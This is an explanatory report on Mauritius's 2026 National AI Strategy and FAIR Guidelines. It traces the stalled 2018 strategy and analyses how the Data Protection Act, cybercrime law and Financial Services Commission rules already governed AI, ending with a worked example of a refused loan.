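# Mauritius's 2026 AI strategy and its FAIR Guidelines

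## What Mauritius adopted in April 2026

On 9 April 2026 the government of Mauritius launched two documents about artificial intelligence, both issued by the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation (the ministry). The National AI Strategy (the Strategy) sets out what the government wants AI to do for the country over the rest of the decade. The FAIR Guidelines (the Guidelines) accompany it with guidance on responsible AI for anyone who builds, buys or uses an AI system in Mauritius. FAIR stands for Fairness, Accountability, Inclusiveness and Integrity, and Responsibility. Neither document is a law, and ignoring either carries no penalty in itself.

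### A small economy that buys in its AI

Mauritius is an island state in the Indian Ocean, about 2,000 kilometres off the south-east coast of Africa, with some 1.2 million inhabitants. The Strategy, formally titled *AI for Mauritius*, describes the country as a "small, open and services-oriented economy". Finance, tourism and computing are large employers. The information and communication technology industry made up 5.6% of GDP in 2024 and employed 34,500 people, according to the Economic Development Board's *EDB Strengthens Mauritius–Ethiopia Links, Unlocking Opportunities in Education, Investment and Technology*. The state adopted computers early, setting up a Central Information Systems Division in 1971 and passing a National Computer Board Act in 1988.

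The government concedes in the Strategy that international assessments find little advanced AI research, few specialist AI firms and few experts in small economies like its own. In the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation's *FAIR Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials accordingly expect "a significant proportion" of the AI systems used in Mauritius to come from external vendors. They give no count, and an external vendor could be Mauritian. But with so few local AI firms, most of these systems presumably come from abroad, and the large general-purpose models underneath them almost certainly do.

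The ministry's AI Unit, which led the work on both documents, offers them as data files on its web page *Public AI Documents*. The page also has a demonstration chatbot that answers questions about the documents by passing each question to a model from Anthropic, an American company. The minister, Avinash Ramtohul, seems aware of the problem of relying on foreign AI. In a Mauritius Times (2026) interview that August, headlined "We cannot purchase our way into becoming an AI nation", he argued for building capability inside government, universities, businesses and communities.

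This dependence matters for a text on ethics because it means that most of the organisations the ministry can hope to influence are *deployers*, organisations that put an AI system to use, whether they built it or bought it. A Mauritian hospital, for example, can rarely get a foreign company to change how it trains a model, but the hospital can decide whether to buy the system, on what terms, and what to let it do.

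### The launch, and some dates that disagree

The launch took place in Phoenix, a town in central Mauritius. In his keynote address, Ramtohul presented AI as a driver of economic transformation and spoke of helping Mauritian start-ups enter regional and continental markets. Other ministers, members of the National Assembly and the United Nations Resident Coordinator, Lisa Simrique Singh, attended, along with people from business, universities and civil society.

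Mauritius launched the Strategy on 9 April 2026. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which helped to prepare the Strategy and had an official at the ceremony, gives that date in its own notice, UNDP (2026), as does the AI Unit's page. The news site iAfrica reports that the AI Unit unveiled the Strategy on 10 April, and *Mauritius AI strategy signals shift in betting and gaming compliance*, in the trade publication Focus Gaming News, dates the unveiling to 10 April and the announcement to 14 April. UNDP published its notice on 10 April, so reporters most likely mistook the publication date for the date of the event.

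UNDP is a very reliable source for dates, but it is less detached about the merits of the documents. It ran consultations for the Strategy using its own method for writing national AI strategies, and its resident representative contributed one of the forewords. Its description of the Strategy as "a comprehensive roadmap" is therefore a participant's assessment of joint work.

Sources also differ on the years the Strategy covers. In the text, the ministry says it developed the Strategy for "2025 to 2029 and beyond". The AI Unit labels the same text 2025–2030, while iAfrica and others in the press write 2025–2029. The earlier end date is better supported, since the Strategy derives from two plans that run from 2025 to 2029, the Government Programme and the Digital Transformation Blueprint (the Blueprint), which is the government's plan for digital services. Nothing in the text makes the Strategy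 lapse in either year, so the discrepancy is mostly one of labelling, though it would matter to anyone who wanted to hold the government to a deadline.

The start date is odder, because more than fifteen months of the period, counted from January 2025, had passed before the launch. The Prime Minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, dated his foreword 13 February 2026, and on 13 March UNDP (2026) still described the government as formulating the Strategy. The Guidelines' data file gives the year as 2025, although the public launch was in 2026. The Guidelines have no end date, and the ministry calls them a "living governance instrument" that it intends to revise as needed.

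Both texts are easiest to find through the AI Unit's page, which is outside the government's web domain. The files closely follow the designed documents, including the forewords and page numbers. They are a better guide to the contents than the press summaries, several of which get basic points wrong.

### What FAIR stands for

The ministry calls the four parts of the acronym pillars, and gives each a fairly specific meaning.

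*Fairness* means developing and using AI without unjustified bias, discrimination or exclusion. It does not mean treating everyone identically. An organisation has to use judgement about what the system is for and whom its errors would hurt, and it should test the system more thoroughly when errors could do more harm.

*Accountability* means that somebody identifiable should be responsible for developing and deploying each AI system, somebody should oversee it, and people affected by its decisions should have a way to challenge them.

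The I in FAIR stands for two separate ideas, *Inclusiveness and Integrity*. Under inclusiveness, the ministry wants the gains from AI to reach beyond a few large players, and it mentions small firms and poorly resourced public bodies in particular. Integrity concerns conduct and covers the rule of law, data protection, security and protection against misuse.

The ministry uses *responsibility*, as distinct from accountability, to mean care over time. An organisation should continue monitoring a system after deploying it, keep records, and adjust or withdraw the system if its risks become unacceptable.

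Official texts word the "I" in FAIR differently. The Guidelines use "Inclusiveness and Integrity", while the Strategy and the AI Unit's page use "Integrity & Inclusion". In his foreword to the Strategy, President Dharambeer Gokhool lists only fairness, accountability, inclusiveness and responsibility, and iAfrica gives the same list. The order makes no difference, but leaving out integrity drops the half of the pillar that refers organisations to the law and to the security of their systems.

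Mauritius's FAIR acronym is unrelated to the FAIR data principles, which a group of researchers published in 2016. Under those principles, scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They cover how to store and describe a dataset so that other people and their software can use it. A dataset could satisfy all four and still be an unfair basis for deciding who gets a loan. The two are easy to confuse because the government also writes at length in the Strategy about open and interoperable data.

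### A strategy, guidelines, a playbook and a law

The ministry states that the Guidelines are "not a strategy, a law or an operational manual". It intends a separate instrument for each of those purposes. The differences would matter, for example, to a Mauritian bank that wants to buy software that scores loan applicants.

The Strategy shows the bank the direction of government policy. The government wants more AI in several sectors, including financial services, and proposes credit scoring as one of the uses for supervised trials. The Strategy does not require the bank to do anything. The Government of Mauritius describes it as "strategic direction rather than technical prescription", and it does not mandate any technology, project or vendor.

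Under the Guidelines, a bank that uses software to score loan applications should decide who authorises the software and who oversees it, check the data for bias, and make sure that staff can review or override a score. The Guidelines set out principles and practical considerations, and the bank has to work out how they apply to its own lending.

For that kind of detail, the ministry refers to an AI Playbook, which it says provides "operational guidance, tools and implementation support". If the bank is to assess risk under the Guidelines, it would hope to find the method in a playbook.

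The Data Protection Act 2017, by contrast, is a law. It applies to the applicants' personal data even if no one at the bank has read the Guidelines, and the bank can be penalised for breaching it. A *sector regulator*, a public body that supervises one field, may add its own rules. The Bank of Mauritius regulates banks, and the Financial Services Commission regulates insurers and investment firms. The ministry states that the Guidelines do not replace existing laws or change any regulator's powers.

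The Strategy describes the Guidelines as "the first draft of the principles", which suggests something more provisional than the "stable reference point" that the Guidelines themselves offer. The Strategy also lists nine ethical principles of its own, which overlap with the Guidelines' four pillars but don't match them, so Mauritius has two official lists of AI principles.

### Lifecycle, risk and the word "non-binding"

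Three terms recur throughout the Guidelines, and none of them is peculiar to Mauritius.

The *AI lifecycle* is the series of stages that a system passes through from first idea to retirement. The ministry counts six: conception and design; data collection and preparation; development and testing; deployment and use; monitoring and adaptation; and decommissioning or withdrawal. Thinking in stages is useful because a single round of checks before launch would miss later problems. A system can pass every test on the day of purchase and then get worse because its users change their habits or the data it relies on goes out of date. A deployer that buys a finished product has little say over the middle stages, but it still decides whether AI suits the task at all.

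Under a *risk-based* approach, organisations take more care where more could go wrong. The ministry defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and ties it more to how a system is used than to the technology. Software that summarises text is low-risk when a clerk uses it on the minutes of a meeting. If a doctor relies on the same software to condense patients' records before choosing a treatment, a missing sentence could lead to an injury. To help organisations classify their own uses, the ministry outlines four indicative *risk tiers*: low, medium, high and unacceptable. The tiers have no legal effect, so an organisation whose use of AI resembles the ministry's examples of unacceptable risk has not broken any rule on that account alone.

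The Guidelines are *non-binding*, which means they create no legal duty and nobody can be fined or sued merely for failing to follow them. Conduct they discourage can still be illegal under other laws. For example, a company that trains a system on personal data it had no right to use may well be in breach of the Data Protection Act, with or without the Guidelines.

### Ethics first, without a duty

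The Guidelines are not mandatory, so the headline of TechCabal's *Mauritius’ new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* is wrong about them, as is the article's reference to "enforceable standards". The official wording makes the mistake easy to make. In the Strategy, the government speaks of "enforcing ethical safeguards" through the Guidelines, and in the Guidelines, the ministry at one point asks organisations to treat its expectations as "ongoing obligations". The Strategy's phrase comes from a passage about supervised trials of new AI products, where a regulator could perhaps make good behaviour a condition of entry. Outside such a setting, it is hard to see who would enforce the Guidelines, or with what power.

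TechCabal's claim that ethics came first is easier to defend in a more modest sense. The Mauritian government published its ethical principles together with its AI plans, before most of those plans had started and without waiting for something to go wrong.

The central question about the April 2026 documents is what putting ethics first amounts to when the ethics text is not binding. It may amount to very little, because organisations can ignore voluntary principles without penalty and foreign vendors may never hear of them. But voluntary principles sometimes become binding. A regulator can copy one into its rules, Parliament can turn one into law, or a ministry can write one into a purchasing contract, so that the supplier has to comply or lose the sale. Each of these steps would leave a public record, so evidence can settle the question.

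## 2018 to 2024: the first AI strategy and why little of it was carried out

In November 2018 a government working group published the *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the first document of its kind in Africa according to *Empowering Africa* (2024), a survey of AI adoption across the continent. Egypt published its own in July 2021. The Mauritian working group proposed a council to oversee the work, financial help for companies and a permanent committee on ethics. The government acted on only a small part of this, and the documents of April 2026 could stall in the same way.

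### Seven meetings in a month

The strategy grew out of the June 2018 Budget. In the speech, which MBC Radio's *Budget 2018/2019* reproduces, the finance minister promised a "new growth pole" made up of AI, fintech (financial technology) and blockchain (a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter). The minister also said the government was setting up a Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council. Defimedia's *Budget 2018-19* (2018) also reported plans for a steering committee under the Prime Minister's Office.

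The Secretary to the Cabinet, the country's most senior civil servant, chaired a steering committee with three working groups, one of them on AI. The AI group met seven times over a month. The Ministry of Finance handled the logistics, and the Economic Development Board, the state agency that promotes investment, wrote the report. These details come from *Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

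An investment agency therefore wrote a plan that the information technology ministry had to carry out. The finance ministry was also involved, but that apparently didn't help with funding.

### What the working group expected of AI

Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists the large problems the group had in mind, including falling productivity, moderate growth and an ageing, declining population. The government was to begin with pilot projects to show that AI worked, and AI was to become a pillar of the economy over the medium to long term. Eight years later, the Government of Mauritius' *National AI Strategy 2025-2030* still referred to "a new economic pillar".

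The group set out strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats for each of six main sectors: manufacturing, health, agriculture, fintech, transport and the ocean economy, which includes fishing, ports and other business at sea. It also had ideas for energy and government.

Some of the ideas were quite specific. *AI–Citizens' relationship* (Hendawy and Ansari, 2023), which compares the Mauritian and Egyptian strategies, quotes passages on smart irrigation, drones and cold storage for farms, and on predicting traffic incidents and public emergencies. The group also saw a chance to develop medical tourism. For government, it imagined chatbots to answer citizens' questions, software to monitor public spending for fraud in real time, and assistants to summarize citizens' feedback for lawmakers.

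Other projects had little to do with AI. *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, a summary in the Commonwealth's database of digital policies, includes blockchain for tax payments, land registration and health insurance. The group seems to have been planning for a general technology boom, with AI as the most promising part. It was also writing four years before the release of ChatGPT, so the government would have needed to rethink the plan by 2023 even if it had carried out every recommendation.

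### Grants, tax credits and a campus for 100 students

To get companies moving, the group recommended a mixture of funding and tax measures for start-ups in AI and fintech. The Commonwealth lists them:

- matching grants, where the state adds to what a company puts in
- tax credits and other fiscal incentives
- equity financing, where an investor provides money in return for a share of the company
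- training grants
- investment of profits into AI

These were recommendations. The government would have had to put each measure into a Budget or a law before a company could claim a tax credit.

On skills, the group wanted to bring in foreign experts in the short term and then create an AI campus for around 100 students, with a programme supported by local universities and international specialists. It also wanted universities to make programming compulsory in every subject. Hendawy and Ansari criticise the group for considering only employees' skills and not the public's. That seems a little harsh, since the Commonwealth also mentions lifelong learning and awareness campaigns, although awareness campaigns wouldn't teach people to use online services.

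### Ethics, left to a committee

The 2018 group addressed ethics by recommending a permanent ethics committee, a special working group to amend the data protection legislation, and policies on open access to data. It listed these alongside more commercial requests, such as speeding up an intellectual property bill and updating the rules on mobile payments and crowdfunding.

The data protection recommendation concerned the Data Protection Act 2017, which had taken effect only in January 2018. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) criticises several parts of the Act and reports no sign that Mauritius had amended it to address those criticisms. Neither the ethics committee nor the special working group appears in the OECD.AI entries on what followed the strategy.

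Hendawy and Ansari searched the text for words connected with access and equality. "Infrastructure" occurs 20 times, "citizen" ten times, and "accessible" once, in a sentence about farm technology. "Equality" and "inequality" do not occur. Word counts are a crude measure, and Hendawy and Ansari report that the group suggested using AI for social inclusion. But they also looked at the passages on health care and digital services and found nothing on how everyone would get access to either. Hadebe and Chetty (2025) reach a similar conclusion on rights and inclusion in *Decoding Mauritius’ National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*.

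In 2018, a bank or hospital would have had to wait for a committee to write guidance, but today it can at least read the Guidelines.

### The council that was supposed to run it

Almost everything in the 2018 strategy depended on the Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council. It was to have ten members, drawn from government, business and international experts. They would steer the projects, monitor the social and economic effects, bring interested parties together and advise the government. They would also work with the Economic Development Board to draw up a roadmap, according to Digital Watch.

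The strategy's reliance on the council probably explains much of why little of it was carried out. The working group had named sectors and projects but left much of the detailed planning to the council. If the council didn't function, nobody was responsible for deciding which project came first, what it would cost and which ministry would pay.

Sources disagree about how fully the council was established. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* credits the Digital Mauritius 2030 Strategic Plan, a broader plan from the same year, with the "convening" of the council, which suggests that it met. *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), a separate OECD.AI entry on the same strategy, says the council was "never fully institutionalized". Kwet Ng, an AI specialist who has proposed an AI Act for Mauritius, told Sivaramen (2026) in *Before AI Shapes Mauritius* that the council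 never had statutory authority and that, as a result, seven years passed without enforceable governance.

All three accounts could be true, since people may have met under the council's name without a legal basis, budget or staff. Ng's complaint about enforcement is more debatable. He wants a regulator and judges the period by the lack of one, but the 2018 group had asked for a body to run projects and give advice. Such a council might have had no enforcement power even if it did everything expected of it.

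### A successor with a wider brief

The government then created a different body, the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council. Zawya reported that Deepak Balgobin, then the information technology minister, counted the promulgation of the council's founding bill among his ministry's achievements. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator lists the council as active, with a start year of 2022.

The new council had the legal basis that its predecessor lacked, but its brief was much wider. By law it advises the government on policy for emerging technologies, promotes their use, advises on building a suitable "ecosystem" for them, and helps to introduce ready-made products that could boost the economy. Neither AI nor the 2018 strategy is named in these objectives. The OECD.AI entry that quotes them is nevertheless titled *Mauritius AI Council* (2025), which could easily mislead readers into thinking the 2018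 council had survived.

*Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* reports that the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council has not focused directly on the 2018 recommendations, partly because they would have required a lot of money and cooperation across sectors. *Mauritius AI Strategy* describes AI as part of the council's "unofficial" mandate. These OECD.AI accounts are much less flattering than Africa-ME's promotional article *The Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council*, which calls the council "a pivotal force driving innovation on the island".

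That explanation is believable, because cold storage for farms, fraud detection in public spending and coding classes at universities involve different ministries with different budgets. An advisory council can recommend these projects but can't make the ministries pay for them.

### Two official versions of what went wrong

*Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* attributes the weak results to the 2018 plan's lack of a robust implementation plan, dedicated funding and clearly defined accountability. These gaps were probably connected, because it is hard to budget for projects that nobody has planned in detail, and hard to hold a minister responsible for a project without a budget or a deadline.

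The website credits the entry to Mauritius's own national contact point, who added it on 9 July 2025. An OECD analyst updated it that December. The harsh criticism may therefore come from a Mauritian official, the analyst or both. If a Mauritian official wrote it, doing so would have been fairly easy, because the government had changed after the November 2024 election and the failed plan was its predecessor's.

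On the same day, the national contact point added *Mauritius AI Strategy*, a milder account with no criticism of the strategy's planning or funding. It mentions "an initiative to develop AI policies based on the strategy" but does not name any of the policies, and it treats the Emerging Technologies Council as a form of follow-up.

The two entries contradict each other even on basic facts. One lists the strategy as inactive and complete, with 2018 as both its first and last year, while the other lists it as still "proposed or under development". One reports that the strategy has not been evaluated, and the other that it has been but the results are not public. The milder entry has "Don't know" for whether budget information is available.

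No detailed government defence of the 2018 strategy has emerged. The strongest evidence in its favour is perhaps Mauritius's international ranking. In 2022 the country scored highest in Africa, and 57th of 181 overall, in the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights. But the index measures how prepared a government is to use AI, and part of the score comes from having a national AI strategy, even if none of its projects have started.

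### What a second strategy would have to do differently

The new Strategy starts from a better position in at least one respect, because the body responsible for it already exists. In 2018 the equivalent body was still a recommendation. The government says it has established the AI Unit to support coordination and oversight and to guide the Strategy into operation. But the Unit sits inside one ministry, and the Emerging Technologies Council struggled with work that needed several ministries. It would be a good sign if another ministry changed or dropped a project because the AI Unit asked it to.

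Ng told Sivaramen that the 2025–26 Budget set aside 25 million rupees, roughly half a million US dollars, for a Public Sector AI Programme. No one has been able to show that the 2018 strategy received as much, but this would be a small sum to spread across health, farming, education and transport. One year's allocation is also weak evidence of the next year's. Stronger evidence of continued funding would be an allocation in each Budget, followed by figures for what the government actually spent.

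The Strategy is weaker on dates. The government wants Mauritius to be a trusted regional leader in responsible AI "by 2029 and beyond", which sets no firm deadline, and the Strategy does not mandate any specific project. This leaves room to adapt as the technology changes, which would have helped the 2018 group, but a project with no start date can slip for years before anyone calls it late. Kevin Ramkaloan, who chaired the Strategy's core team and heads the business association Business Mauritius, seems aware of this risk. He writes in his foreword that the Strategy's impact depends on "disciplined implementation".

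Public reporting would be the easiest of these to provide. If the ministry had published even a short annual list of which 2018 recommendations it had adopted, postponed or abandoned, its contact point could not have filed two incompatible accounts in one day. A similar list for the Guidelines would include the contracts and sector rules that have adopted their principles.

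## 2017 to 2025: the laws and sector rules that already applied to AI

There is no sign that Mauritius ever set up the ethics committee proposed in 2018, but organisations using AI there still had to follow laws, most of which are general and do not mention AI. In the guide *Corporate Governance 2026*, Katz, Juddoo Prayag and colleagues (2026) at the law firm ENS point to the Data Protection Act 2017, the Cybersecurity and Cybercrime Act 2021 and the ordinary duties of company directors, which cover AI when it matters to a company's strategy, risks or customers. The main exception is financial services, where the regulator has written rules specifically for AI.

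### Who has to follow the Data Protection Act

The Parliament of Mauritius passed the Data Protection Act 2017 in December 2017, and it took effect on 15 January 2018. Much of its wording resembles the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but some of the differences matter for AI. The Act applies whenever an organisation uses a computer to process information about an identifiable living person (section 3), so it covers AI systems as well as simpler software such as spreadsheets.

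Most of the duties fall on the *controller*, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. This is usually the deployer. A hospital that buys diagnostic software decides which patients' records go into it, so the hospital is the controller. If the vendor handles the records on the hospital's behalf, it is a *processor*, and the two need a written contract requiring the vendor to act only on the hospital's instructions (section 31(4)). If the vendor uses the records for something else, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that purpose (section 31(5)).

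This would be hard to enforce against a foreign vendor. The Act covers companies established abroad only if they use equipment in Mauritius to process data, and passing data through the country doesn't count. The GDPR, by contrast, covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A chatbot company with thousands of Mauritian users but no office or servers in Mauritius may well be outside the Act, unless a court counted the users' phones as the company's equipment.

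The Act binds the State, but it does not apply when ministries, departments and public agencies exchange information on a need-to-know basis (section 3(4)). Public-sector AI often depends on combining records from several departments. The Act doesn't cover that step, but it does cover what each ministry then does with the combined records.

### Grounds for using personal data

An organisation needs a legal ground before it processes anyone's data (section 28). Consent is one. The other grounds apply when the processing is necessary for:

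- a contract with the person, or steps they asked for before signing one
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- historical, statistical or scientific research
- the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party, unless the harm to the person makes the processing unwarranted

A company that wanted to train a model on its customers' records would probably rely on legitimate interests, because if it relied on consent it would have to prove that each customer had consented (section 24). It would also have to show that training was compatible with the purpose it first collected the records for (section 21). For example, a furniture shop that collected customers' addresses for deliveries could not easily justify using them to predict who will repay a loan.

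Public bodies have more freedom because "any task carried out by a public authority" is a separate ground for processing personal data, with no explicit requirement that the task serve the public interest. Processing the data of anyone under 16 requires a parent's or guardian's consent (section 30), which gives children more protection. A school would need to collect this consent before using tutoring software.

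Section 29 sets stricter conditions for *special categories* of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation and criminal allegations. Anyone who processes personal data without a legal ground commits an offence and faces a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (roughly US$2,000) and up to five years in prison.

### When software makes the decision

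Section 38 of the Data Protection Act was the closest Mauritius came to a general law on AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or significantly affects them. This includes decisions based on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's health, reliability, finances or performance at work. An organisation can still make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

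An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must take "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, but the Act does not list any. Under the GDPR, the measures must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The Mauritian Parliament kept most of the surrounding structure but left out these minimum measures, so the right is considerably vaguer.

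The word "solely" is another weak point. If an employee approves each of the software's recommendations, the employer can argue that a person made the decision, even if the employee spends three seconds on each. The Act has no test for how much thought the employee must give each recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Mauritian courts don't have to follow that ruling, though they might find it persuasive.

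Section 38(3), by contrast, may be too strict. It prohibits organisations from basing the automated evaluation of a person on special categories of data, even if the person consents. Health data is a special category, and predicting someone's health counts as profiling. Read literally, the subsection would rule out software that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from medical records, even though section 29 permits the use of health data for diagnosis. A court would presumably reconcile the two provisions.

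When organisations collect data, they must also tell people about any automated decisions, explain "the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences (section 23). People can request the same information later, along with a copy of their data (section 37).

### Impact assessments and data sent abroad

Before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, an organisation has to carry out a *data protection impact assessment* (section 34). This is a written study of what it plans to do, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce those risks. Three of the situations that call for an assessment are common in AI:

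- extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people
- large-scale use of special categories of data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, for example with cameras

If the assessment indicates a high risk, the organisation must consult the Data Protection Office, which enforces the Act. The Office must prohibit the processing if it thinks the plan breaks the law (section 35). So for some of the riskiest uses of AI, Mauritius has had something close to prior approval since 2018. But the duty applies only to personal data, so an AI system that forecasts electricity demand from weather records would not need an assessment, even though it could fail badly.

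The rules on transfers abroad (section 36) affect many more organisations, because much of the AI used in Mauritius probably runs on foreign servers. An accountant who pastes a client's tax file into a chatbot hosted overseas is sending personal data to another country. To do so lawfully, the accountant's firm could give the Data Protection Commissioner, who heads the Office, proof of appropriate safeguards. It could instead obtain the client's explicit consent after explaining the risks, or show that the transfer is necessary for a reason on the Act's list, such as performing a contract. The Commissioner can suspend or prohibit a transfer.

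Read literally, the section bars public authorities from relying on proof of safeguards when exercising their functions, although that would be the natural ground for a ministry using foreign software. This looks like a drafting slip, because the matching restriction in the GDPR concerns consent, but it could still cause problems for a cautious government lawyer.

### Wide powers and small fines

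The Commissioner is independent of the government, at least on paper. Section 5 of the Data Protection Act has from the start required the Commissioner to examine any proposal for automated decision making that may harm people's privacy, and to ensure that the harm is kept to a minimum. The Commissioner can also investigate complaints (section 6), demand information (section 7), order an organisation to fix a problem (section 9) and audit its systems (section 46). Officers can search premises with a magistrate's warrant (section 11).

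The fines are much lower than the GDPR's, which can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Mauritius, the maximum penalty where no specific one applies is a fine of 200,000 rupees (roughly US$4,000) and five years in prison (section 43). For ignoring the Commissioner's order to fix a problem, the maximum is 50,000 rupees and two years in prison. Only a court can impose the fine, after a conviction, and no prosecution can begin without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

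A fine of US$4,000 would hardly deter a large bank, though its managers might take the risk of prison more seriously. A court can also order an offender to stop a continuing breach or forfeit equipment. For a company whose business depends on one scoring system, an order to stop using it would cost far more than the fine. The Act has no section on compensation, so people who lose money through a bad automated decision would have to sue under the general law.

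### Computer crime and critical systems

Offences under the Cybersecurity and Cybercrime Act 2021 include unauthorised access to computer data, electronic fraud and using a fake profile to cause harm. They apply whatever tool the offender uses, so electronic fraud is still an offence when AI writes the messages.

Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people, are a harder case because the harm may not involve fraud or a break-in. The Data Protection Act could help, since a recognisable face is personal data, but it exempts purely personal and household activity. Members of the National Assembly were still asking about this in 2026, when Manoj Seeburn questioned the minister about safeguards against deepfakes, disinformation, invasions of privacy and identity theft (allAfrica, *Avinash Ramtohul souligne l'importance de protéger les droits des citoyens*, 2026).

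Mauritius also has a framework for protecting critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on. ITWeb Africa's *Mauritius sets cyber laws framework* reports that the first phase covers financial services, public services, communications and broadcasting, energy and water, and transport. Under the framework, an AI system that helps to run the water supply would need protection from attackers. Because these rules concern security, a system could meet them and still treat people unfairly.

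### Investment advice by algorithm

Since 12 June 2021, Mauritius has required anyone offering a robo-adviser to hold a special licence. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Services (Robotic and Artificial Intelligence Enabled Advisory Services) Rules 2021* (2021) apply to software that provides personalised investment advice or portfolio management "with limited human intervention".

A licensed company needs at least three directors, one of them independent and resident in Mauritius, capital of 600,000 rupees, and insurance of at least 2 million rupees. The board must ensure that the algorithms keep working as intended and that competent staff develop and review their methods, even if the company outsources that work. The company cannot outsource the key processes behind the tools that clients use. It must keep a copy of all advice, the client information behind it, and details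 of every algorithm. An independent expert approved by the Commission must evaluate the algorithms at least every two years and after any material change.

The company must tell clients what they are buying, how it decides whether a product suits them, and what could cause it to stop the service or bring in human judgement. It must also warn them that no statutory compensation scheme will protect them if the company fails.

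These rules are much more demanding than anything else in Mauritian law on AI, and they show that the country could regulate an AI product in detail when it wanted to. They also apply to very few people. A robo-adviser that recommends shares needs a licence under them, but a lender that uses similar software to reject loan applications does not.

### Nine principles for insurers and investment firms

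The Commission addressed AI more broadly in the Financial Services Commission's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Financial Services* (2025), guidance for insurers, wealth managers and other financial institutions that are not banks. It took effect on 19 September 2025, almost seven months before the launch of the FAIR Guidelines. The nine principles are:

1. *Fairness and bias mitigation*, including regular audits for bias
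2. *Transparency*, including a way for customers to complain about AI-driven decisions
3. *Accountability* for errors and malfunctions
4. *Privacy*, including impact assessments
5. *Security* against attacks
6. *Environmental sustainability*, including attention to energy use
7. *Human-centricity*, with human oversight of critical decisions
8. *Continuous monitoring and evaluation*
9. *Compliance and ethics*

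The guidance is most useful on systems that insurers buy from vendors. The Commission notes that insurers often can't inspect a vendor's code or find out where the training data came from, which makes it hard for staff to supervise the system properly. It suggests monitoring the system's inputs and outputs, keeping a backup, and having a "kill switch" that turns the system off under conditions set in advance. It also warns that if many insurers depend on one vendor, a single failure could disrupt much of the industry.

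The Financial Services Commission calls the principles non-binding, and in *FSC issues Guidance Notes on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) it only "urged" companies to adopt them. Katz and colleagues nevertheless consider them "material to supervisory expectations". A company that ignored them could expect questions from the Commission, which issues its licence.

In one more strongly worded passage, the Financial Services Commission writes that companies "are required" under section 38 of the Data Protection Act to let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest an automated decision. The Act does not contain these three rights, and a financial regulator cannot add them through guidance, but they are a sensible interpretation of its phrase "suitable measures" and match the GDPR. If a company refused to provide them, the Data Protection Commissioner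 or a court would have to decide whether the Act implies them.

### Banks and universities

The Bank of Mauritius does not appear to have issued anything comparable on AI. An inventory of Mauritian AI rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster lists the robo-advice rules under finance but nothing from the central bank. However, the page also refers to "Maltese laws", so it may not have been checked carefully.

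Banks must follow several guidelines on technology. The Bank of Mauritius's guideline on cloud computing, issued under its statutory powers, has applied since September 2022, and in 2023 the central bank set minimum requirements for managing cyber and technology risk. Its *Guideline on Outsourcing by Financial Institutions* holds banks "fully responsible" for activities they outsource, so a bank is still responsible if its vendor's software produces a faulty credit score. None of these guidelines gives guidance on bias or on explaining a score to a customer.

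The Higher Education Commission, which regulates universities, has issued AI guidelines for its sector. The Data Protection Act still applies, so a university that let software reject applicants would have to comply with section 38.

### A refused loan

When a lender's software gives an online loan applicant a low score and automatically rejects her, her legal position depends partly on whether the lender is a bank or a company licensed by the Financial Services Commission.

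| What she might want | From a bank | From a non-bank lender |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software decides, and the logic involved | Law (section 23) | Law (section 23) |
| A copy of her data | Law (section 37) | Law (section 37) |
| Correction of errors | Law (section 39) | Law (section 39) |
| An impact assessment before the lender used the software | Law (section 34) | Law (section 34) |
| "Suitable measures" to protect her rights | Law (section 38) | Law (section 38) |
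| A person to review the refusal | FAIR Guidelines | FSC guidance and FAIR Guidelines |
| Checks for bias | FAIR Guidelines | FSC guidance and FAIR Guidelines |

The lender would probably argue that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The applicant could reply that a loan officer could have made the decision and that the software was merely cheaper. The Act doesn't define "necessary", so either side might win. Explicit consent would be a safer basis for the lender, but the lender would still have to take suitable measures.

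If a loan applicant asks for an explanation, she has a right to know the logic involved, but she may get only a general description. She could learn that the software considers income and past repayments without finding out which of them counted against her. If her file lists a debt she has already repaid, the lender must correct it without undue delay. But no section requires the lender to score her again, so she might have to reapply.

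She may also suspect discrimination. The lender cannot base the score on her ethnicity, religion or health, but sex, age and address are not special categories, and an address can be a fairly good indicator of ethnicity or income. The Data Protection Act requires "fair" processing but does not define a fair score. The Equal Opportunities Act 2008 prohibits discrimination more directly, but she would struggle to prove it without access to other applicants' results.

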